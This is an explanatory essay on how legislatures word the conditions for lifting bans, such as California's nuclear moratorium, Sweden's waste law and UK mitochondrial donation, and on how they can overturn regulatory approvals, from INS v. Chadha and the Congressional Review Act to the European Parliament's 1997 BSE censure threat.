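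Congress almost ended California's moratorium by declaring the question answered. In 1982 the Senate adopted, without debate, an amendment stating that the new Nuclear Waste Policy Act satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House left it out to avoid overriding state law. If the amendment had become law, the condition might have counted as met even though the country still had no repository.

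The federal government was supposed to start taking used fuel from reactors by 1998, but it has yet to open a permanent repository, even though Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site. In *AB 2647* (2026), California's Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications reports that neither the state commission nor the NRC has found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists. No Californian body or company could do much about this, because a utility can't open a federal repository and the commission can't approve a disposal method on the federal government's behalf. A repository in another country wouldn't be enough, because the law requires American approval.

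The moratorium's effect on construction is harder to establish. A new plant needed 12 to 14 years of planning, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one before filing its notice of intention, so a company had to believe years in advance that the ban would end. A trial judge found that the utilities would revive their plans if he struck down the moratorium and certain other provisions. But the utilities later told the Supreme Court that they would not build again in California unless courts invalidated most of the state's certification system. Utilities elsewhere in the United States also stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s. The ban may have blocked few plants in its first decades, and it matters more now that some companies want to build again.

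California's legislators considered loosening the state's ban on new nuclear plants this year. Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced AB 2647, which would have let the state approve reactor designs licensed by the federal government since 2005, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). By May, legislators had changed the bill to require a study instead, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September. The energy commission must assess the potential of new nuclear plants by 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026), and the ban remains in force.

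The new law also expressly allows state agencies to evaluate nuclear power. Calderon had complained that they left it out of their 2021 models of a carbon-free electricity system because of the moratorium. The 1976 law did not forbid such modelling, but officials had little reason to study plants nobody could build. A moratorium can thus discourage some of the work legislators would need to reconsider it.

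In April 2026, New Jersey dropped a nuclear waste condition from the 1970s that it could not meet. It replaced the condition with one it could meet, which requires new plants to use modern methods of storing waste. Legislators called the old standard "an obsolete and artificial barrier", according to FOX 5 New York's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*.

### Sweden's demand for "absolutely safe" storage

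Sweden had six reactors running, four under construction and three planned when its parliament passed the Nuclear Power Stipulation Act in April 1977. Elam and Sundqvist (2007), in *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management*, describe the law as a way of holding a divided government together. The prime minister, Thorbjörn Fälldin of the Centre Party, had promised voters he would stop the expansion of nuclear power, but his Liberal and Conservative partners wanted to expand it. The Act let them postpone the argument by turning it into a question about waste.

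The Act covered reactors whose owners had not applied for final approval by October 1976, according to KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979). To load fuel, an owner had to show "how and where" an "absolutely safe final storage" was possible, in the unofficial translation published by SKB, the reactor owners' waste company. The owner could show this either for unreprocessed used fuel or for the waste left after reprocessing, in which case it also had to produce a reprocessing contract. The owner did not have to build the store first.

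Unlike the Californian utilities, the Swedish reactor owners could produce the missing evidence themselves, and they had a strong reason to hurry because finished reactors were standing idle. They set up the Nuclear Fuel Safety project (KBS), in which some 450 scientists and technicians worked for nine months and wrote more than 60 technical reports. Under the project's plan, the industry would seal reprocessed waste in canisters of lead and titanium, surround them with bentonite clay and bury them about 500 metres down in the bedrock, so that several barriers stood between the waste and the surface. A government committee had published a similar concept a year earlier, but the law gave the industry a reason to pay for developing it quickly.

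The State Power Board then applied to fuel Ringhals 3, a reactor on the west coast. *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants* (Johansson 1978) reviewed the application, which relied on the KBS report and on reprocessing contracts with a French state company. The government now had to decide whether the storage was absolutely safe. Geologists disagreed about cracks in the rock and its stability over thousands of years, and the argument spread to newspapers and public meetings. According to Elam and Sundqvist, politicians looked for experts whose opinions suited the policy they already favoured.

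Part of the dispute was about the word "where" in the Act. The anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen argued that geologists would have to examine a particular site for several years before anyone could say whether it had enough sound rock. It also claimed that the industry would not wait and that officials were silently helping the industry get around the law. Folkkampanjen was not neutral, but the Act did require a place as well as a method, and the KBS project had spent only nine months on both.

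In October 1978 the government decided that the application fell short until more drilling had shown a large enough body of suitable rock. The Centre Party could describe this to its voters as a refusal, while its partners could call it approval subject to a few more boreholes. The Stipulation Act had kept the coalition together for about a year and a half, but this compromise over applying it failed. Fälldin resigned the same month, and the Liberals formed a minority government.

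The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 changed the politics again. Within weeks the Swedish parties agreed to hold a referendum, and in March 1980 about 58 percent voted for options that let six more reactors start. Folkkampanjen says the government had decided before the vote that the KBS plan would count as satisfying the Act if those options won. If so, the referendum result determined whether the plan met the Act's requirements, even though geologists had not settled the question about the bedrock.

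The research continued after the political fight ended. A 1984 law replaced the Stipulation Act and required reactor owners to keep working on disposal and submit their research programmes for regular review. Their later design, KBS-3, buries used fuel in rock without reprocessing it. *Final disposal for used nuclear fuel*, by the law firm Lindahl, reports that the government gave permission in 2022 to build a repository based on this design. By then Ringhals 3 had been producing waste for four decades. The Stipulation Act led to unusually good research on disposal, but it let owners start their reactors on the basis of a plan, long before Sweden had a place to put the waste.

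### Britain's vote on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria are small structures that supply a cell with energy. They carry a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits from its mother, and faults in it can cause severe and incurable disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, before or after fertilisation. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter may pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

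British law had banned clinics from using eggs or embryos altered in this way. In 2008 Parliament amended the law so that ministers could permit the technique by regulation to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, but only if both Houses approved the regulations. The government would choose when to hold that vote, and Parliament would judge for itself whether the evidence was good enough, because the amendment set no scientific test.

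The government asked the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to review the science first. The authority's expert panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014, each time finding no evidence that the techniques were unsafe and asking for further experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, published an ethical review in 2012, and the authority also consulted the public. The British ban applied to treatment, so scientists could still do the research legislators were waiting for, running laboratory experiments on embryos under a research licence.

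Ministers laid the regulations permitting mitochondrial donation before Parliament on 17 December 2014. The House of Commons approved them on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128 (UK Parliament, *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation*, 2015). Some members disputed the government's claim that the technique was not genetic modification (Progress Educational Trust, *MPs vote overwhelmingly in favour of mitochondrial donation*). In the House of Lords, Lord Deben moved an amendment that would have blocked the regulations. His supporters were concerned about safety and compliance with European law. Peers rejected the amendment by 280 votes to 48 (UK Parliament, *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation*, 2015). The United Kingdom became the first country to permit the technique by regulation (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation*,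 2015).

Some of the experiments the panel wanted were unfinished at the time of the vote. A legislature that wants assessment finished before approval might object to that, but the vote did not entitle any clinic to treat patients. The authority waited for a fourth expert review in 2016, which considered new laboratory results and recommended cautious use for selected patients. It licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. The clinic also needs approval for each patient, which requires the authority to find a significant risk that her child would develop serious mitochondrial disease.

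In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that seven women had given birth to eight babies after the treatment. None of the babies showed signs of mitochondrial disease, and tests found little or no faulty mitochondrial DNA. This is encouraging, but eight births are few. Even if 31 percent of such children went on to develop the disease, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of the first eight would (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The children are also still young, and some mitochondrial diseases appear later in life. Case-by-case licensing lets the authority learn from each birth before it approves many more.

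### How to word an exit condition

The three laws differed most in who could supply the missing evidence.

| | Condition for lifting the ban | Who decides | Who can supply the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1976 | A demonstrated and federally approved means of permanent waste disposal | State energy commission, subject to rejection by the legislature | Mainly the federal government | Still in force in 2026 |
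| Sweden, 1977 | Proof of how and where waste can be stored with absolute safety | The cabinet | The reactor owners | Fuelling resumed after a referendum in 1980 |
| United Kingdom, 2008 | A vote of both Houses on regulations | Parliament | Researchers, under licence | Lifted in 2015, with a licence for each clinic and approval for each patient |

A condition that nobody with an interest in approval can meet works as a ban. If legislators want a ban, it would be more honest to say so. If they want an answer, they should require it from someone who can produce it. Sweden did this by requiring proof from companies that were losing money every month. The drawback is that those companies also chose what to study and how to present it. The legislature can reduce this problem by making applicants pay for research that an independent body commissions, and by making all the results public.

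The condition also needs a measurable standard, ideally a numerical one, because no amount of testing can show that something is absolutely safe. If n independent trials produce no failures, they rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05, or roughly those above 3/n when p is small. A regulator would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a product fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Sweden's parliament had set a standard that no borehole could satisfy, so the decision depended on how literally each party took the word "absolutely".

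Requiring trials with no failures can be a mistake even when the law sets a sensible limit on the failure rate. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses, a product that fails once in 3,000 is three times safer than required, but it has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. The law could instead allow a few failures in a longer series of trials, as long as the upper estimate of the failure rate stays below the limit. Nobody can run such trials on a nuclear waste repository that has to last for thousands of years, so there the law can set a maximum radiation dose and name the outside body that must check the calculations.

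An exit clause for reactors might read: "The commission shall license no new reactor until it finds that at least one site in the country can hold used fuel for 100,000 years without exposing anyone to more than 0.1 millisievert a year. It shall publish its conclusion every two years. If it cannot make the finding, it shall list the missing evidence and say who can provide it." That dose is about 4 percent of what an average person receives each year from natural sources. Experts could still disagree about whether a particular site meets the standard, but they would all be applying the same one. If California's law had required such reports, Californians would have learned decades ago that meeting its condition depended on the federal government.

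Who decides whether the condition has been met also matters. In Sweden the cabinet decided, and its members had made opposite promises about nuclear power, so any finding was likely to break up the government. California handles this better. A specialist commission makes the finding, one chamber can send it back once with reasons, and the legislature needs a statute to reject it a second time. This procedure would work equally well with a condition that, unlike California's, could be met.

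The law should also specify what happens if the question stays unanswered. If the moratorium lasts until the finding, its supporters can keep it by blocking any change to the law, as California's experience shows. If it lapses on a fixed date, applicants have a reason to wait instead of doing the research. A middle course is to require legislators to vote after, say, five years on whether to renew the ban, change its condition or end the ban. They will probably face more pressure from industry at that vote than when they passed the law, because firms will know by then how much the ban costs them.

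A moratorium on new approvals usually spares products already in use, and sometimes unfinished ones. Sweden left six reactors running, and California exempted four that did not begin commercial operation until the 1980s. All ten added to the waste that had prompted the laws. Exempting them may be reasonable, since shutting a working plant or abandoning a half-built one costs far more than refusing a planned one, and the country has to deal with the existing waste anyway. But a moratorium therefore works best before many products are in use. If the danger comes mainly from products already on the market, the legislature also needs a power to suspend existing approvals.

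## Can a legislature overturn an approval it thinks premature?

For about fifty years, the US Congress could overturn an approval with a legislative veto, a resolution of one or both chambers that did not need the president's signature. Congress first put a veto clause in a statute in 1932, and by 1975 it had put 295 of them in 196 statutes, according to a count the Supreme Court quoted in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which ended the practice. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) lists veto clauses in laws on dangerous products and activities, including pesticides and offshore oil. Since 1983, Congress has had to pass a new law to overturn an approval, and a president who supports the approval can veto the bill.

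### The end of the legislative veto

Jagdish Rai Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972, and the immigration service moved to deport him. The Attorney General could suspend a deportation if the person had lived in the country for seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974 an immigration judge found that Chadha met these tests. The law required the Attorney General to report each suspension to Congress, and either chamber could cancel the suspension until the end of its next session.

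The House of Representatives acted a few days before its deadline. In December 1975 Joshua Eilberg, who chaired the subcommittee on immigration, introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others. He told the House that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and that these six did not meet the legal requirements, particularly on hardship. Members had no printed copy of the resolution. They passed it without debate or a recorded vote, and the immigration service ordered Chadha's deportation.

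The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, since Chadha could have stayed in the country without the resolution. The resolution was therefore legislation, which the Constitution required the House to send to the Senate and the president. Burger conceded that the veto might be useful but held that this could not make it constitutional. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that modern government needed more flexibility, according to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*.

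Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought the House had acted as a court by deciding whether one person met a legal test. His point applies equally to licences, because an applicant claims to meet criteria set by law. The majority left open whether Congress could order the deportation of a named person even by statute.

The ruling binds only Congress. California's nuclear moratorium still gives each chamber of the state legislature such a veto. In Britain, either House of Parliament can annul many ministerial regulations within 40 days. The House of Commons has not done so since 1979, because the governing party normally has a majority there.

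### What Congress can still do

Congress can still require an official to report a decision and wait before it takes effect. During the waiting period, legislators can pass a law against the decision, but if they do nothing, it takes effect. The Court noted in *Chadha* that it had approved such a report-and-wait clause in 1941. Congress used one in 1973, when it passed a law to delay new rules of evidence for the federal courts, and it later revised the rules.

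Arms sales show how much power Congress lost. The president must notify Congress of large sales and wait, usually 30 days, before going ahead. The law originally let the two chambers together block a sale without the president's agreement, but after *Chadha* Congress changed it to require a resolution that the president could veto. In 1986 the House voted 356 to 62 and the Senate 73 to 22 to stop a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the sale to win back senators. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of the required two-thirds. Under the old law, the first votes would have blocked the sale. Still, the waiting period gave Congress time to get the most controversial weapons removed.

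Congressional committees also kept some influence through informal clearance, in which an agency agrees to ask a committee before it acts. In 1984 Reagan said he would ignore a clause requiring NASA to get committee approval before exceeding certain spending limits. The House Appropriations Committee threatened to repeal the clause along with NASA's permission to exceed the limits. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, offered to keep seeking the committees' approval voluntarily.

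Informal clearance works much less well for licences. The committee could take away flexibility that NASA wanted, but an applicant who meets the legal criteria for a licence may have a right to a decision based on those criteria. Pressure from legislators can also invalidate the decision. In 1966 a federal appeals court threw out an order against the food company Pillsbury because senators had questioned the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission about the case while it was pending.

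The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to pass a law overturning an agency's rule. An agency must report each new rule to both chambers before it can take effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) explains. Congress then has a limited period, generally 60 days in session, to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote, but a disapproval resolution needs only a simple majority. The resolution then goes to the president. If it becomes law, the rule loses all effect, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

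### Counting the votes

The table shows how many votes against a regulator's approval of a product would stop it if the president supports the approval and every member of Congress votes.

| Procedure | Votes needed to stop the approval |
|---|---|
| One-chamber veto (void since 1983) | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate |
| Two-chamber veto without the president (void since 1983) | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate |
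| Disapproval resolution or ordinary law | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate |
| A law under which the approval takes effect only if Congress votes for it | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate |

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president needs only 146 representatives or 34 senators to protect an approval. By December 2025, presidents had vetoed 17 disapproval resolutions, none of which repealed its target rule, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Another 42 had become law, and President Trump had signed 38 of them, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025).

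Most successful resolutions cancel rules made under a previous president. The American Action Forum points out that presidents rarely sign away their own administration's rules, so the Act usually works only when the White House has changed parties and the new president's party controls both chambers. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reports that President Biden vetoed every resolution against his own administration's rules that reached him. A new Congress can consider rules from roughly the last 60 working days of the old one.

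Aspen Public Radio's *CO senators split on energy permitting bill amid pushback* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They will have the votes to pass resolutions against approvals by Trump's agencies, but Trump can veto those resolutions, and overriding a veto would require many Republican votes.

The last row of the table shows a legal way around the president's veto. Congress could pass a law that treats a regulator's approval as a proposal until both chambers adopt it by joint resolution. Either chamber could then block the approval by voting it down or not voting. Congress would first have to get that law past a president, and it could use the procedure only for a small number of decisions each year, such as licences for new reactor designs, because with hundreds of applications, most would wait for a vote even if nobody opposed them.

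### California's emission waivers

In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel California's vehicle-emissions waivers, which are very like licences. Federal law generally stops American states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but the EPA must grant California a waiver unless it finds that the state's standards fail one of three tests. Under President Biden, the agency granted waivers for rules on cars, trucks and heavy-duty engines. The rule on cars would have effectively banned the sale of new petrol-only cars by 2035.

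The Biden EPA had stated that these waivers were not rules under the Congressional Review Act. In February 2025 the Trump EPA sent them to Congress as rules anyway, without explaining the change. Three Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for its opinion. GAO replied in *Observations Regarding the Environmental Protection Agency's Submission of Notices of Decision* (2025) that its reasoning about a similar waiver in 2023 still applied. The Act borrows its definition of a rule from an older law on administrative procedure, which distinguishes rules, which apply general principles to future conduct, from orders, which settle particular cases on their facts and expressly include licensing. The EPA had considered specific requests from California and given it permission, so by GAO's reasoning the waivers were orders. Even if they were rules, they concerned one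 named state, and the Act excludes rules of "particular applicability".

The waivers' supporters in Congress had the better reading of the text, but the line between rules and individual decisions is "often-fuzzy", as the Yale Journal on Regulation puts it. A waiver goes to one state, yet it affects every manufacturer that sells vehicles there, and other states can adopt California's standards. The White House Office of Management and Budget argued in its *CA Waiver Letter to GAO* (2025) that GAO has no power to decide what a rule is. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's environment committee, told Axios (2025) that anything an agency sends to Congress as a rule is a rule.

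The Senate's parliamentarian, its adviser on procedure, agreed with GAO. Neither opinion was binding, and the Senate passed a disapproval resolution on 22 May 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *California State Motor Vehicle and Engine Pollution Control Standards rule (2023)*. Trump signed all three resolutions in June, and California has sued. It is not entirely clear what the resolutions cancelled, because GAO had pointed out that two of the documents the EPA submitted only announced waivers. The EPA had granted the waivers themselves in separate documents, which it had not sent to Congress.

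Congress has gone further in 2026. In April Trump signed a resolution ending a 20-year ban, imposed by the Interior Department in January 2023, on new mining across about 225,000 acres of national forest near the Boundary Waters, a wilderness area in Minnesota. In June the EPA sent Congress more of California's waivers. California sued again, and in September Judge Beryl Howell ruled against the agency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California rules on air pollution from ships under challenge* (2026), she wrote that the EPA had either misled Congress or unlawfully relabelled the waivers, but accepted that courts cannot stop Congress from voting.

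The House voted that month to cancel waivers for rules on ships in port, by 216 to 211, and on harbour craft, by 214 to 208, according to Random Lengths News' *Congress Aims To Repeal Harbor Clean Air Rules* (2026). The Senate passed the resolution on ships by 51 to 46 on 3 December, as Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026) records from the official roll call. The decision then rested with Trump, and the Senate was expected to vote on harbour craft next, according to LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026). If Trump had vetoed the resolution on ships and the same members had voted on an override, it would have needed 285 votes in the House and 65 in the Senate, 69 and 14 more than the resolution had received.

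### What this means for licences and permits

If an agency can turn a waiver into a rule by sending it to Congress, it could perhaps do the same with a drug approval or a reactor licence. Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on Capito's committee, warned that every executive action could now count as a rule. Capito expected such cases to be very rare. The precedent gives Congress little help against a regulator that is approving things too quickly now, because that regulator has no reason to submit its own licences for cancellation. Members of Congress can ask GAO to declare that an unsubmitted decision is a rule, and in 2025 such declarations opened several federal land plans to disapproval. But on GAO's reasoning a licence is an order, so GAO would presumably find that it is not a rule.

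The precedent is much more useful to a new administration that wants to undo its predecessor's approvals. Even an old approval may not be safe, since Congress overturned the Minnesota mining ban more than three years after it began. A court might eventually rule that individual decisions fall outside the Act, but the Act forbids judicial review of actions taken under it. A disapproval resolution that both chambers pass and the president signs also meets the requirements in *Chadha*, and judges may be reluctant to question the procedure the Senate used to pass it. Ann Carlson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute was in "uncharted territory".

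Disapproval is also a poor remedy for an approval that is merely premature. Suppose that a regulator licenses a reactor before it finishes studying the risk of flooding, and Congress disapproves the licence. If the study later shows that the site is safe, the regulator may still be unable to issue the licence, because the Act bars reissuing it in "substantially the same form". The Act does not define that phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service. A better law would suspend the approval until the regulator completed the missing work.

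### Objections in the European Parliament

In the European Union, Parliament's power depends on the legal form of the decision. The Commission adopts a delegated act when a law lets it supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts. Parliament can block a delegated act by a majority of all its members, and in January 2016 it rejected draft rules on baby food because they allowed too much sugar. To apply a law to particular cases, the Commission usually adopts an implementing act, which Parliament cannot block. Parliament can only state that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers under the law. The Commission must then review the draft but may adopt it unchanged.

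The European Commission authorises genetically modified crops by implementing act. After the European Food Safety Authority gives its opinion, the Commission puts a draft decision to a committee of national officials. The committee can approve or reject the draft by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Governments are so divided over these crops that they usually don't reach a majority either way, even on appeal, so the Commission decides.

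Parliament began objecting regularly to these authorisations in December 2015. By its own count, it passed 36 objections in the term that ended in 2019 and 38 in the term that ended in 2024, and it has passed more since. Three concerned growing crops in the EU, and the rest concerned imports for food and animal feed. The Commission still authorised nearly all the imports. It has not authorised the two new types of maize that companies wanted to grow, but many national governments also opposed those, so Parliament's objections may have made little difference.

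Parliament had more success when it went to court. In 2019 it objected to a draft authorisation for chromium trioxide, a cancer-causing chemical used in metal plating. The Commission authorised several uses in December 2020, and Parliament sued. In April 2023, more than two years after the authorisation, the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of it, partly because the Commission had approved the uses despite serious gaps in the evidence on workers' exposure. The court let the annulled parts stay in force for up to a year so that users would not have to stop at once.

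### Should politicians judge single files?

The House's treatment of Chadha supports the view that legislatures should not overturn individual approvals. A year earlier, Eilberg had brought a similar resolution against six other people. When a member asked whether it contradicted the Attorney General's decision, Eilberg said it did not, although its purpose was to overrule that decision. The member withdrew his objection. Representatives who could misunderstand a one-page resolution about six people would probably do worse with thousands of pages on a drug.

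Congress had already learned how long individual cases take. Before 1940, a person facing deportation could stay only if Congress passed a special law. In 1937 the House spent five and a half hours on four such bills without deciding any of them. In 1948 Congress began requiring both chambers to approve each suspension of deportation, and within a year a House committee called the system "not workable". The one-chamber veto of 1952 saved time because legislators could ignore most cases, but it left them little reason to read the files.

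EU law limits the European Parliament's objections to a legal question, but its resolutions on modified crops also dispute the scientific assessments, for example over weedkiller residues. This weakens the defence that legislators could use a veto only to check that the regulator followed the required steps. A legislature that rejects one crop after another for similar reasons objects to the whole class, and should change the law on all of them.

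Having the legislature write the checklist and somebody else apply it would be more reliable. A law might say: "An approval takes effect 60 days after the regulator sends the legislature its completed assessment. If the reviewing officer certifies within that time that a required item is missing, the approval has no effect until the regulator supplies it." Legislators could use the 60 days to question the regulator and point out gaps to the officer. No vote would cancel the approval, so the clause would avoid the problem in *Chadha*. The product could still reach the market once the assessment was complete.

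Choosing the officer is harder. In the United States, the officer could not be the head of GAO, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. An official the president can dismiss may hesitate to block an approval the president wants. A court would be more independent but slower, and somebody would have to bring the case. The European Parliament can sue the Commission without showing that an approval harmed it, while individual members of Congress usually cannot bring such a case against an American agency.

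## What happened when the European Parliament threatened to dismiss the Commission?

The European Parliament cannot cancel most of the Commission's product approvals, but it can dismiss the Commission, though it has never done so. Its most successful threat came in 1997, after an inquiry into "mad cow disease", when it gave the Commission nine months to reform or face a vote on dismissal. The Commission moved its scientific advisers out of the agriculture department, made their work more transparent and hired more inspectors. These reforms changed how the EU assessed risks to food, but did not stop the Commission from approving a product before its scientists had finished studying it.

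### The rules of censure

A tenth of Parliament's members, currently 72 of 720, can propose a motion of censure. If Parliament has voted on another censure motion in the previous two months, the sponsors need a fifth, or 144. At least 24 hours must pass between the announcement and the debate, and another 48 before the vote. Del Monte reports that the delay is meant to keep members from acting "under the emotional spell of the session". Members vote by roll call, so each member's vote is public.

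A motion to dismiss the Commission needs two-thirds of the votes cast and more than half of all members, which is hard to reach. If all 720 members vote, the motion needs 480 votes, so 241 opponents can block it. If only 500 vote, two-thirds would be 334, but the motion still needs 361. Members also have political reasons to hesitate, because Parliament often sees the Commission as its ally against the national governments in the Council.

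After a successful motion, the commissioners stay on to deal with "current business" until their successors take office. The treaties do not define that phrase, but Del Monte takes it to include routine tasks and urgent decisions, which would probably cover many product authorisations. A Commission dismissed for approving a pesticide too early could therefore keep approving other pesticides for months.

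During the BSE crisis, members of the European Parliament came up with conditional censure, in which Parliament announces that it will vote on dismissing the Commission unless the Commission meets certain demands by a certain date. This procedure is not in the treaties.

### What the BSE inquiry found

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s, mainly in feed made from the remains of other animals. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in ten people. The Commission banned exports of British beef, and in July the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into how Britain and the EU had handled BSE.

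The committee, led by the German Christian Democrat Reimer Böge, put most of the blame on the British government. But in a leaked draft of its report, it also accused the Commission of apparently putting the beef market ahead of public safety, according to the weekly newspaper European Voice (1997). The Independent reported that one of the Commission's errors was letting Britain export contaminated cattle feed to other EU countries after Britain had banned it at home.

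Manuel Medina Ortega, the Spanish Socialist who drafted the report, made further charges when Parliament debated it. According to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, he said the Commission had threatened to sue countries that tried to protect themselves with their own restrictions. He also said it had agreed to lift the embargo on British gelatine because Britain was threatening vetoes. Jacques Santer, the Commission's president, replied that the gelatine embargo was still fully in place.

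The inquiry also examined the scientists who advised the Commission. According to Just Food's *UK caused BSE fiasco says EU Parliament*, five of the nine members of the Scientific Veterinary Committee were British, and the chairman usually was too. Most of the cases were in Britain and British scientists knew the disease best, which could explain their majority. But their government also had the most to lose if the committee found that beef was dangerous.

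The Commission's agriculture department ran this committee and others like it, so the officials who were supposed to support the beef market also managed the experts who judged whether beef was safe. Members of Parliament complained that farming interests dominated decisions about public health.

### How the threat developed

Santer offered changes before the inquiry had finished. On 15 January 1997 he told the committee that he wanted to move the scientific committees on food from the agriculture commissioner, Franz Fischler, to the consumer affairs commissioner, Emma Bonino. She would also take charge of a new veterinary inspection office in Ireland. European Voice described the plan as an attempt to prevent a vote of no confidence. Santer chose changes the Commission could make by itself because national governments were resisting his plan to turn the inspection office into an independent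 agency.

The inquiry's members disagreed about what to do next. José Happart, a Belgian Socialist, wanted to dismiss the Commission immediately. Böge preferred a conditional censure that would give the Commission until the end of the year to carry out the committee's reforms. In early February the committee voted 16 to 13 to leave conditional censure out of its report, according to Smyth, in *MEPs' censure of Commission avoided*.

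The Commission had argued that such a threat was illegal. It had the sole right to propose most EU laws, and it accused Parliament of trying to force particular policies on it. The argument has some merit, because a Commission that proposes whatever Parliament demands, for fear of dismissal, has lost much of its independence. But the treaty allowed Parliament to censure the Commission over any of its activities. If Parliament could lawfully dismiss the Commission in November for failing to reform, it could presumably warn the Commission of this in February. The dispute never reached a court.

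After the committee's vote, the political groups could still raise dismissal in the full Parliament, and they did so on 19 February. Members passed a resolution by 422 votes to 49, with 48 abstentions, that postponed their verdict until November. Pauline Green and Wilfried Martens, who led the Socialists and the Christian Democrats, opposed immediate dismissal. Green said it would cause an institutional crisis lasting months and do nothing to improve health, European Voice reported. A vice-president of her group wrote in *BSE debate at Strasbourg*, a letter printed in The Irish Times, that it would be slightly unfair to sack this Commission for mistakes that were mostly its predecessor's.

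Happart had meanwhile gathered enough signatures for an immediate motion. Parliament rejected it on 20 February by 326 votes to 118, with 15 abstentions, European Voice reported. Parliament then had 626 members, so the motion needed at least 314 votes.

The resolution received 422 votes, about nine-tenths of those cast for or against it. That many votes would have been more than enough to dismiss the Commission. The November deadline was therefore a more serious danger to Santer than Happart's motion, although the members who voted for probation had not promised to vote for dismissal when it ended.

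### What the resolution demanded

The resolution appeared in the Official Journal on 17 March 1997 (issue C 85, pages 55 to 61). It endorsed the inquiry's findings and required "urgent and effective" action on openness and consumer protection before November, according to RFE/RL's *EU* (1997). The inquiry's most important recommendation was to move responsibility for food safety from the agriculture department to a stronger consumer affairs department. Butler (1997) reported in *EU to seek pounds 1bn refund from Britain over BSE crisis* that the inquiry also called for the Commission to recover more than £1 billion in slaughter subsidies from Britain.

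The resolution did not legally bind the Commission or Parliament. Parliament can ask the Commission to act, but a court could not enforce a resolution of this kind. If the Commission had done nothing, members would have needed to submit a new motion of censure in November, collect the signatures, wait three days and win both majorities. The Commission had only the group leaders' word that they would do this. Green said publicly that the Socialists would submit a motion if Santer's reforms turned out not to be real.

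### What the Commission changed and what it refused

In April Parliament set up a second temporary committee to check what the Commission was doing. The table shows how the Commission had responded to the main demands by November.

| Demand | Commission's response |
|---|---|
| Take food safety away from the agriculture department | Moved the scientific committees and veterinary inspections to consumer affairs |
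| Open up the scientific committees | Made their workings public and replaced them with eight new committees |
| Inspect more | Announced 100 more inspectors |
| Give Parliament more say over health laws | Supported the change, which needed the national governments' agreement |
| Sack the officials responsible | Refused, saying there were insufficient grounds |
| Recover EU money from Britain | Refused on the same ground |

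The new scientific committees held their first meetings that month. Their eight chairmen also sat on a central steering committee with eight other members, according to CORDIS's *First meetings of new scientific committees for consumer health*. In October the governments signed the Treaty of Amsterdam, agreeing to give Parliament an equal say over animal and plant health laws meant to protect the public. Parliament thus gained power for itself as well as better advice for consumers. Böge had admitted in January that the inquiry was partly about "the balance of power between institutions", European Voice reported.

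By September it was fairly clear that Parliament would not dismiss the Commission. The inquiry had made 70 specific criticisms, and European Voice reported that Böge thought matters were "moving in the right direction". He praised the reorganisation, the greater openness and Bonino's firmness over British beef exports, but warned the Commission to hand over documents about illegal shipments. The Commission sent its 114-page final report on 20 October. The follow-up committee adopted its own report on 6 November, and Parliament closed the matter with a resolution on 19 November.

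Böge welcomed the reforms, according to The Irish Times' *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism*, though the committee was unhappy that no officials had lost their jobs and that Britain would keep the money. Parliament settled for partial compliance. Dismissing 20 commissioners over two refusals would have been strange after they had accepted most of the recommendations, and the Commission presumably knew this when it refused.

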